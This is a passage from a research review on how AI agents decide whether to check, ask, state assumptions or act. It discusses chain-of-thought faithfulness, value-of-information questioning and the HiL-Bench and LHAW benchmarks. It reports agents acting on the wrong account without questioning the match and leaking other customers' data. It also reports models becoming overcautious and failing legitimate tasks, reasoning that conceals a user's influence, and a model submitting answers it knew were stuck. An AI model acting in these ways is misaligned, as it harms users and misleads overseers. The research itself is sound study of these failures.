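Models could also disclose what influenced them in the reasoning they write before answering. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Hase and Potts reward reasoning that lets a reader predict what the model would do if the question were different. In the main version of their method:

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours answer B, and then answers it again without the cue.
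2. A second model reads the reasoning from the first attempt and predicts the answer to the version without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to state that the cue influenced it, trying up to ten times until the second model predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the informative reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

On one set of logic questions, the second model initially identified only 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed gpt-oss-120b's answer. After training, it identified 87%, with a false alarm rate below 3%. With Qwen3-235B, training scored 25 points higher than the best prompt on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, although a prompt that described the whole test to the model was also fairly effective.

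The training doesn't teach the model to ignore the cue. In one example, a user asks whether she was wrong to eat a donut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks she wasn't. Before training, the model agrees with her without mentioning her opinion in its reasoning. After training, it reasons that eating the donut was inconsiderate, writes that it will adjust its answer to match her view, and agrees with her.

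Training helped much less with other kinds of change. When the second version of the question differed in more general ways, such as asking for the least instead of the most, training improved predictions by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, even that gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Training on cues that argue against an answer raised the combined score only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts also found that training on planted cues did not help with general changes, or vice versa. An agent that has learned to admit when it follows a user's opinion might therefore still fail to mention that it is relying on a backup.

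### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model's written reasoning can help a reader predict its answer even if that reasoning didn't produce the answer. Researchers often test whether it did by editing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared this test with a more direct one in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* They gave Qwen3-4B chains of two to six lookups among made-up names and had it write down each intermediate result.

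For the direct test, the researchers used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They replaced the activations at one written step with those from another run in which that step had a different result. If the model was using the step, its final answer should change to one the researchers could work out beforehand. This happened in 76.9% of cases, compared with about 11% when they made the substitution at a random position.

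Editing the text of the same steps produced the predicted change in 88.2% of cases. This figure may be higher because a model can follow an altered step when it rereads its reasoning, even if it was not relying on the original step. The gap was widest, at about 20 points, for the shortest chains. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore recommend treating scores from text editing as upper limits.

For the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the share of steps that passed the direct test fell from 68% for chains of two lookups to 30% for chains of six. The larger model's share stayed between 75% and 79%. Both models are small, and the task is artificial and can hardly be done without intermediate steps. An agent's choice between deleting and archiving could depend much more on things it never writes down.

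### Influences that a model does not recognise

Testing only the changes a model suggests will miss influences it doesn't recognise. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) searched for these influences by removing one word at a time from a model's reasoning and recording when the next word changed. They then asked the same model whether removing the word would make a difference. Depending on the model and the questions, the two Qwen 3.5 models wrongly said no for 31% to 80% of the influential words, and the two Gemma 3 models for 11% to 46%. When the researchers removed words from the prompt and measured the effect on the whole response, the models failed to recognise between 9% and 68% of the influential words.

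A change of wording often leaves the decision unchanged. In the researchers' example, removing the word "and" changes the model's next word from "complete" to "significant". The instructions for the whole-response test also told models that common function words are almost always filler, which encouraged them to say no. But some of the unrecognised words did affect answers. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers found the most influential word that Qwen 3.5 4B considered irrelevant and blocked the model from using it directly. Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 81.2%, whereas blocking a random candidate word raised it only to 73.5%.

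Developers should therefore also test changes that ought to make no difference, such as replacing "clear out" with "tidy up" in the manager's request.

### When to rerun and what it costs

Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1.90 on each behaviour they investigated thoroughly, with 10 to 15 edits and 30 runs for each. A lighter version, with 5 to 8 edits and 10 runs for each, cost about $0.90. These figures cover the investigating model but not the models being tested, which ran on the researchers' own servers and wrote at most 500 tokens per response.

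Agents are more expensive to test because their runs are longer. Testing one change with 30 runs before it and 30 after would cost $30 if each run cost 50 cents. That is a small price for checking a common task before releasing an agent, but a deployed agent can't rerun itself 60 times before every deletion.

Rare behaviour takes more runs to test. Karvonen and colleagues left out any behaviour that occurred in fewer than 30% of runs, because random variation would have obscured the effect of an edit. If an agent wrongly deletes records in 3% of runs, there is a 40% chance that it won't do so in any of 30 runs. A developer would need 99 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong deletion, and many more to show that an edit had prevented them.

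Models can reduce the number of reruns needed by suggesting what to test. Karvonen and colleagues described four odd behaviours to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. In at least 60% of attempts, the models' first three guesses included the cause that other researchers had already identified. A developer can collect suggestions from the agent and other models, then use the reruns to test the most important ones.

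An agent's own account may be enough when an error would do little harm, as with the format of a report. For decisions like deleting the only copy of a customer database, Li and colleagues advise checking what a model says about itself with more rigorous methods, such as an explicit experiment. One model predicted the effect of a hint correctly 83% of the time, which still means it was wrong in about one case in six.

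## Choosing whether to check, ask, state or proceed

Once an agent knows which of its assumptions matter, it has to decide what to do about each one. It has four options, and it should usually consider them in this order:

1. Look up the answer, if a search or a test can settle it safely.
2. Ask the user, if the answer is worth more than the interruption.
3. State the assumption and take a step that the user can undo.
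4. Proceed without saying anything.

### The four options in the records example

Suppose each question reduces the payoff by 0.3 because the manager has to stop and answer it. Knowing whether the backup works is worth 2.04, so asking about it gains 1.74 on average. Knowing the report format is worth only 0.25 and knowing the release time is worth nothing, so the agent should not ask about either.

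The agent may be able to check the backup without asking the manager. If a trial restore into an empty database costs 0.05 and shows for certain whether the backup works, the agent gains 1.99, more than it would gain by asking. Reading the backup log is less useful because the log shows only half of real failures. A log with no failures lowers the chance of a broken backup from 1% to about 0.5%, and the manager's answer is then still worth about 1. The log would have to show about 85% of real failures before a clean log made asking unnecessary.

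The agent should pick a format for the report and say which one it picked. A wrong format causes a loss of 0.5 if the manager discovers it late. Suppose the loss is only 0.2 if the manager reads a note stating the format and asks for a document straight away. The agent is wrong half the time, so the note reduces the average loss by 0.15 and takes a second to read. A note about the release time would not reduce the loss and could distract the manager from the backup.

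None of these calculations gives the agent permission to delete anything. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that act on their own initiative, treats staying silent, asking, offering help and acting as options in one decision, but separates the agent's record of permissions from its beliefs. Only a verified event, such as explicit consent, changes that record. An agent that is 99.9% sure the manager would approve a deletion therefore still needs approval if the company requires it. In the survey, staying silent means waiting and watching, so the records agent could also wait for tonight's backup to finish if the deadline allowed.

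### Estimating what a question is worth

An agent at work has to estimate the value of a question, and it can do so by simulating the conversation. *Value of Information* describes a method with four steps:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It considers several questions with fixed answers, such as yes or no, and predicts how a user with each intention would reply.
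3. For each reply, it estimates the probabilities again, which lets it calculate the value of the question.
4. It subtracts the cost of asking. If any question has a positive net value, it asks the best one and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

The experiments tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a version of 20 Questions, the models had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. They also had to predict which of three flights a customer would prefer, and to shop on a simulated website from a request with details removed.

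They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it was unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score in 20 Questions, after subtracting a penalty for its questions.

| Cost per question | Net-value method | Best alternative | What the alternative did |
|---|---|---|---|
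| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never asked |

The comparison gives the alternatives an advantage, because the researchers tried many settings for them and reported the best one at each penalty for asking. The net-value method had no threshold to tune, yet it beat them at the three lower penalties. It lost to them at the two higher ones, and at 0.20 it would have done better by never asking. An agent with accurate estimates should not lose by asking on average, since it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. Gemini probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

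### When the user can correct the agent

Many methods assume that the conversation ends when the agent acts. In practice, a user who receives a spreadsheet can reply that it should have been a document. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include this possibility in a system called REVOIR. In simplified form, it compares two values:

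value of acting = expected result now + P(correction) × (expected result after correction − cost of correction)

value of asking = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question and answer

Answering a question always takes the user some effort, but correcting the agent takes effort only when it has guessed wrong. This favours acting before asking when the agent is choosing the report's format, but not when it is deleting records that have no working backup, because a correction can't bring them back.

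To estimate these values, REVOIR has a language model propose five possible intentions and score how well each fits the conversation so far. In the question-answering test, the model also generates five candidate questions and simulates an answer to each question under each intention. REVOIR applies no penalty to messages within a word limit that the user sets, and a penalty that grows with length beyond it.

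That test used ambiguous questions with several documented meanings. A simulated user knew the intended meaning, and another model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran a version of REVOIR that chose questions by information gain. With Llama 3.1 8B, when the agent's first answer ended the conversation, REVOIR scored up to 0.55 with 5.6 questions. The information-gain version scored at most 0.54 and asked up to nine questions.

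When the user could correct an answer, REVOIR scored 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections in total, while the information-gain version scored 0.58 with 6.9. REVOIR was the only method tested that needed less help from the user once corrections were possible.

The differences in quality are small. Answering immediately scored 0.49, and even a model that had the right answer and only had to rephrase it scored only 0.62. Prompting Llama 3.1 8B to reason before it asked or answered scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions, almost the same as REVOIR's 0.544 with four. But REVOIR beat this kind of prompting with two stronger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini.

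REVOIR had a larger advantage in simulated cooking tasks, where each user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% of a new user's preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked by about six percentage points, so some of its gain must come from making better use of the answers.

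Giving a model more time to reason did not have the same effect. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low", and its answers improved little. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think it used the extra reasoning to compose an answer instead of considering whether it needed more information.

### How answers lose value during a task

An answer can be valuable at the start of a task and worthless by the end. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this with an upper limit:

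V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here V(t) is the value of an answer at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. The limit assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. For example, if the records agent has already deleted half of the old records when it learns that the backup is broken, it can save only the other half.

To measure the effect, the researchers used 84 tasks with information missing from the instructions. They supplied that information after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions it needed with full instructions. The agent could not ask for the information, so the results do not depend on whether it noticed the gap. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2.

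The missing information fell into four categories: the goal, an input such as which data to use, a constraint such as a limit or rule, and background context. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro contains repairs to real programs.

| Missing information | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
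|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early nearly restored full performance, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually. On SWE-Bench Pro, every kind of information in the table still helped at 90%, perhaps because an agent can rewrite a program more easily than it can undo some other actions.

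The results of Gulati and colleagues do not support, as a general rule, their abstract's claim that answers after the midpoint leave agents worse off than no answer at all. The clearest example is last-minute input on MCP-Atlas, where the gap is about two cases out of 28. Constraints made no difference on MCP-Atlas even when the agent had them from the start, and there were too few cases of missing context to draw conclusions.

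The researchers also let three of the models ask questions whenever they chose, in 100 sessions of simulated office work per model. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models ask about goals far too late. However, the steep fall in the value of supplying the goal later was found on MCP-Atlas. In the office tasks, supplying the goal made no reliable difference at any point, because the agents usually failed even with full instructions.

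The percentages are only a rough guide to when an agent should ask. It matters more that the agent asks before doing anything that depends on the answer. The records agent should find out early what the manager means by "clear out", since that affects the whole job, but it can leave the backup until just before the first deletion.

### When the probabilities are wrong

If asking a question lowers the value of the result by 0.3, the records agent should ask about the backup whenever its confidence is between 5% and about 99.85%. An agent that should be 99% confident can therefore understate its confidence by several percentage points, to 95% for example, and still ask. But if it says 99.9%, it will calculate that the answer is worth only 0.204, delete the records without asking, and miss the average gain of 1.74 from asking.

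In the 20 Questions experiment, the stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less accurate for diseases, although the diseases carried ten times the reward. The researchers checked only how often the model's most likely answer was right. This is little evidence of whether a model can tell a 1% chance of disaster from a 0.1% chance, which the records agent needs to do.

REVOIR may be too coarse for such cases. Its model scores each possible intention from 0 to 10, and the system divides each score by the total to get a probability. With five intentions and whole-number scores, the smallest probability above zero is 1/41, or 2.4%, so the system would assign either zero or at least 2.4% to a possibility whose true probability is 1%. REVOIR also assumes that the user is unlikely to correct it when it is confident, so overconfidence affects both sides of its comparison.

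Both methods look only one question ahead, so they can miss questions that are valuable only together, such as whether a backup exists and whether the agent has permission to restore it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their one-step estimate is short-sighted.

### A rule that does not depend on probabilities

Zhao and colleagues propose a standard that avoids these estimates. An agent may act only if every claim that the action relies on meets at least one of three conditions:

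- The agent has seen evidence that settles the claim in favour of the action.
- The agent has asked about the claim, and the user has confirmed it or explicitly authorised the action anyway.
- The agent has told the user about the claim while the user can still undo the action.

Asking meets the second condition only if the user's answer resolves the doubt. The standard also doesn't depend on how likely the claim is to be true. An agent that is 99.9% sure of the backup would delete without asking under the net-value rule, but would have to check or ask under this one. That protects against overconfidence but leads to more questions. An agent could use both standards, applying the stricter one only to actions that nobody can undo.

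Agents do not reliably meet the third condition. When 13 earlier agents had a tool for reversing their action, those that had held back without it acted more often. But of the 12 agents that acted in runs where a search had counted a second matching record, 11 told the user about that record in at most half of those runs.

### What agents do when a second record matches

The main experiment tested whether agents notice that a request could refer to more than one thing. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The researchers varied whether one or two reservations matched and how much of this the search revealed. Cancelling was irreversible, and the instructions gave the agent a role but no advice about ambiguity. The researchers ran 16 tasks of this kind on 36 earlier agents and three newer models. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the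 agent acted.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| The first of two, with no warning | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| The first of two, with the limit mentioned only in the tool's description | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
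| One of two, with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most earlier agents stopped when they could see both reservations, but many went ahead when the search showed only one reservation and a count of two. Most could report the count correctly when the researchers asked for it separately, so they had the information but did not act on it. When the count included a second reservation, the three newer models always opened it and then never cancelled either one.

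The earlier agents acted in 8% of the runs in which they opened the second record and 74% of those in which they did not. More cautious agents may simply open more records, so this does not prove that opening the record kept them from acting, but a test on a single model also suggests that it did. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the second record from 8% to 95% and cut the share in which it acted from 95% to 3%. GPT-5.4-mini asked fewer questions when it reasoned more, but it could get the missing information only from the user, whereas gpt-oss-120b could look up the second record itself.

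Even the newer models acted when nothing warned them of a second match. Zhao and colleagues prove that better judgement cannot fix this. If everything the agent can read is the same whether there is one match or two, it must be equally likely to act before asking in both cases. A more cautious prompt makes it ask more often in both cases.

Another prompt told agents to report any ambiguity or contradiction and ask. It reduced action among the earlier agents from 54% to 9% when the search counted a second match. But 16 of the 36 then acted in at most a quarter of runs even when there was only one match, and only seven became cautious mainly when there was a reason to be.

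A user's false claim can make agents more or less careful. When the user asked for a folder to be deleted and said nothing about its contents, agents that were otherwise willing to act deleted it in about two-thirds of runs, although the record showed an item inside. When the user added that the folder was empty, they deleted it in under a third, apparently because they checked the claim against the record. But when a user said that there was only one reservation and the search showed two, agents acted more often, in 78% of runs instead of 65%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check claims about the record in front of them and trust claims about any other record.

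### Changes to the wrong customer's account

Zhao and colleagues simulated a shop where two customers shared a name and postcode, and the standard search tool returned only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning the match. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 Sol in seven.

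Neither newer model changed the wrong account when the search returned both customers. But Claude completed only two of the 40 tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol nine, although both had completed at least three-quarters of a sample of tasks in which just one customer matched. They mostly asked for an email address, which the simulated customer didn't have.

Looking things up also caused leaks. When the search returned both customers, the earlier agents read both accounts to tell them apart, and revealed some of the other customer's data in 30% to 39% of conversations. The best solution was a search tool that required a street address and returned nothing until the address matched one customer. With a truthful customer who knew the address, this prevented both wrong changes and leaks, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer. The tool would return the same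 results to anyone else who knew the address, so a real shop would also need an identity check.

### What developers tell their models to do

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model that has worked out which actions are sensitive to assumptions should ask "clarifying questions as appropriate". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's commentary on an earlier version, lists a guideline that covers both stating and asking: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a later update to the Model Spec, on 18 August, clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A user's claim that a full folder is empty is one such premise.

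*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, Anthropic) puts more emphasis on the risks of holding back. It says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe and that too much caution is as real a risk as harm. It generally favours good judgement over strict rules, because rules can fail in situations nobody anticipated. But it also says that clear rules make most sense when mistakes would be severe enough to make predictable behaviour critical. By that reasoning, a developer could let an agent use its judgement about report formats but require it to verify a backup before every permanent deletion.

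## Measuring agents on tasks with missing or conflicting information

Researchers can score an agent's questions only if they know what is missing from its task. Most therefore take a complete task, remove or contradict a fact in it, and watch what the agent does.

### Building a valid test

Suppose a developer wants to test whether agents notice that a request to delete old customer records doesn't say what counts as old. In the complete version of the task, a manager asks the agent to delete the records of every customer who has not ordered since 14 March 2019. For the incomplete version, the developer removes the date from the request and gives it to a simulated user. The developer could also test a contradiction by leaving the date in the request and adding a policy file with a different one.

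The developer then has to run the agent on both versions. It should succeed when it has the date, since otherwise a failure without the date might only show that it can't write the deletion command. It should fail when it has neither the date nor anyone to ask, since otherwise it didn't need the date. The date must not appear in any file or log that the agent can read, and it must be hard to guess. "Five years ago" would be a poor choice because many agents would pick it anyway.

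The test also needs tasks with complete information, on which the agent is still free to ask questions. An agent that asks about everything can score well if every task is incomplete, but its questions are unnecessary when the task is complete. Many of the agents Zhao and colleagues tested became overcautious in this way when the prompt told them to report any ambiguity.

### The gaps in HiL-Bench

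*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a 300-task test by Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. Half the tasks are repairs to real programs, taken from SWE-Bench Pro, and half are questions from the BIRD benchmark that the agent has to answer by writing a database query.

Specialists planted three to five blockers in each task, 1,131 in total. A blocker is a gap or conflict that stops the agent from doing the task correctly until somebody resolves it. In 42% of blockers, a necessary fact is missing, as when the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told how quick. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as "countries in the Middle East", which people would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for information about schools in northern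 California where the schools listed are in the south.

Each blocker had to meet seven criteria:

1. It could plausibly occur in real work.
2. The result would be wrong or unusable if nobody resolved it.
3. It has one exact answer.
4. The agent can't find the answer by guessing or by trying every possibility.
5. Resolving it does not reveal the answer to another blocker.
6. The answer appears nowhere that the agent can look.
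7. It grows out of the existing task and doesn't add an unrelated requirement.

Independent reviewers checked every task in five or six rounds. The researchers kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

The agent asks its questions through a tool that uses Llama 3.3 70B to compare each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the exact answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". In a check against human labels, 97% of the questions the tool accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. The tool rejects questions that are too broad, and if a question covers two blockers, it answers only one.

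### How Ask-F1 works

HiL-Bench scores questions with two percentages. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of the blockers that it asks about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is low:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 4/50, or 8%. Its score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. If it had found the same four blockers with five questions, it would have scored 80%.

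If every relevant question reveals a different blocker, the formula simplifies to 2m / (n + k), where n is the number of questions the agent asks, k is the number of blockers, and m is the number of blockers it finds. One more question then raises the expected score only if its chance of revealing a new blocker is more than half the current score. An agent scoring 80% should therefore ask another question only if it is more than 40% sure that the question is relevant.

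That threshold does not depend on how harmful a mistake would be. An agent that asks one relevant question in the five-blocker task scores 33%, more than twice the score of the agent that asked 50 questions and found four blockers. Both would fail the task, because HiL-Bench tasks require the agent to resolve every blocker.

### What the models of early 2026 did

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the answers and then with only the ask tool. It also shows the scores for each model's questions.

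| Model and tasks | All answers | Ask tool | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
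| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

Trinh and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the judgement gap. Its size depends partly on how many blockers each task contains. If Claude had an independent 61.2% chance of finding each of four blockers, it would find all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to the 39.3% it achieved on database tasks. With one blocker per task, it would find the blocker in at least one of three attempts 94% of the time. This calculation fits GPT-5.4 less well. It solved 17% of the database tasks despite finding less than a quarter of the blockers, perhaps because the tasks it solved were mostly ones with obvious blockers.

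The GPT models asked few questions, averaging fewer than two per task, although more than half of them were relevant. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind. In another, it used a column called "economic_resilience" even though the background information stated that the database had no such column.

Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, and nearly two-thirds of them were irrelevant, often because they were too broad. Claude asked about as many questions on programming tasks as on database tasks, but its precision was half as high on the programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the programming tasks are closer to common engineering practice, so models rely on what programs usually do. The meaning of business terms in a database is harder to assume.

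*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a summary on Scale's blog, reports that Claude recognised it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment failures", meaning runs in which the agent pursued the wrong objective or made something up. That is nine of only 20 such runs, all on database tasks in which Claude had no ask tool. When it had the tool, it did the same in eight of 20, which is better evidence that recognising a gap doesn't always lead a model to ask about it.

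### Gaps that appear only during the work

Most of the blockers become visible only after the agent starts work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and the ask tool but no way to inspect the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least on contradictions, because the request often contains both conflicting statements. An agent that lists its assumptions before opening any files will miss most of these blockers, however good it is at listing assumptions.

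Earlier tests mostly left information out of the request itself, so they could not measure whether an agent notices new gaps as it works. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes QuestBench as a set of short reasoning problems, each with exactly one missing variable. Ambig-SWE removes details from the bug reports that an agent has to fix. A model can do well on both by reading the request carefully.

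### Training a model on HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues also used the benchmark to train Qwen3 32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 120 tasks from one domain, either databases or programming, and tested it on 30 other tasks from each. Ask-F1 makes an awkward reward because it arrives only at the end of a run, so the researchers replaced it with three parts:

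- The model gains 0.3 for each question that targets a blocker.
- It loses 0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats one it has already resolved.
- At the end, it gains the share of the blockers that it found.

In the task with five blockers, an agent that finds four with 50 questions gets a reward of 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6. An agent that asks nothing gets 0, and one that finds four with five questions gets 1.9. Finding a blocker adds 0.5 to the reward, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new one is above one in six.

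A chart in *HiL Bench*, the copy of the paper on Scale's website, gives the results as percentages.

| Test | Before training | Trained on the other domain | Trained on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-F1, database | 18 | about 30 | 46 |
| Ask-F1, programming | 4 | about 12 | 21 |
| Tasks solved, database | 11 | – | 24 |
| Tasks solved, programming | 1 | – | 7 |

The model was not rewarded for solving the task, so it apparently solved more tasks because it had more of the answers. But each domain had 30 test tasks, so the six-point gain in programming amounts to about two tasks.

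Trinh and colleagues consider the transfer between domains their strongest evidence that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve by itself. Precision rose along with recall, so the model wasn't just asking at random. But every task in both domains had at least three blockers and the same ask tool, so a model that had only learned to expect several gaps, and to ask about exact values and definitions, would also have improved in both. Testing the trained model on tasks without blockers would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that only expects gaps would keep asking.

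### The effect of instructions, and later scores

A model's harness is the software that runs it, controls what it sees and gives it tools. All the models in the original study used the same harness, SWE-Agent. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from May, ran HiL-Bench tasks in the coding tools that developers use. With default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. These tools have their own ways of asking the user a question, but some of them discourage the agent from asking once it has started to write code.

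The researchers then added their own ask tool and stronger instructions. When they told Codex that it must ask and would fail otherwise, it solved 53% of the tasks and asked an average of 4.7 questions, up from 0.5. The same instructions raised Claude Code's rate only to 12%, and the best instructions they found for it reached 15%. Claude Code was affected more by whether the instructions allowed it to infer answers from the existing code.

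GPT-5.5 did not change between the two Codex results, so much of its low initial score came from its tools and instructions. But on every HiL-Bench task, an agent fails unless it asks questions. The same instruction could produce many useless questions on fully specified tasks, and the follow-up includes no figures for such tasks.

Newer models do much better on HiL-Bench, even in SWE-Agent. On 5 December 2026, the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder at 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3, Grok 4.7 at 76.0, GPT-6 Astra at 65.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.0. The scores are unlabelled, but they are probably percentages of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, because GPT-5.4's 9.7 is close to the 9.3% of tasks it solved in the original study, averaged over the two domains. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3 on the leaderboard but averaged 24% in the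 study, and Scale Labs does not explain the difference.

Even measured from 38, the best score has doubled in less than a year, and it now roughly matches what the early 2026 models scored when given all the answers. By the same arithmetic as before, a model that solves 80% of the tasks has to find roughly 80% of the blockers. The scores don't measure how many irrelevant questions the models asked.

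### Sorting gaps by whether they matter

Some of the gaps in an ordinary request are harmless, and a test should include those as well. Pu and colleagues built LHAW, a test published in February 2026, so that it would have both kinds. A language model splits the instructions for a task into pieces of information. It scores each piece on how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it, and ranks the pieces by:

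priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The system then removes one or two pieces. The researchers did not trust the model's opinion of which removals matter, so they ran agents several times on each altered task and sorted the tasks by what happened:

- If every run failed, the missing information was critical to the outcome.
- If some runs succeeded and the runs ended in different ways, the task was divergent.
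- If every run succeeded, the gap was benign, because the agents could infer what was missing.

They discarded altered tasks that had become different but complete tasks. For example, an agent told to "find all users" instead of "find all users between 18 and 34" would see nothing to ask about, but its answer would be marked wrong.

The finished set has 285 altered tasks, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. They come from SWE-Bench Pro, MCP-Atlas and TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company in which agents do office work. A simulated user answers questions about the removed information and tells the agent to use its judgement about everything else.

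On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the original tasks because the researchers had chosen ones it could solve. It solved 47% of the altered tasks when it couldn't ask the user questions and 78% when it could. Being able to ask raised the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points each, but GPT-5.2 asked about two and a half times as many questions for the same gain. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked often, which raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 seldom asked and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

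Trinh and colleagues write that no metric before Ask-F1 penalised over-asking, but LHAW had reported each model's gain per question two months earlier. However, a model that asks one excellent question and misses everything else gets a high gain per question.

Pu and colleagues also found that Sonnet asked fewer questions when the prompt described a less available user, even though the prompt gave no figure for how disruptive a question would be. Sonnet asked 266 questions over 300 runs when the user was described as a supervisor sitting beside the agent and waiting to help. When the user was described as a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 and still got about two-thirds of the benefit, measured by partial progress on the tasks. It averaged 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical tasks with the supervisor and 0.22 on benign tasks with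 the executive.

How information goes missing matters too. Replacing a file name with "the file" could cause agents more trouble than deleting the reference. Pu and colleagues think this is because agents tend to guess confidently at what a vague phrase means, when they would more easily notice that a reference was missing. A manager's instruction to "clear out the old records" is vague in this way.

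### When nobody states the rules

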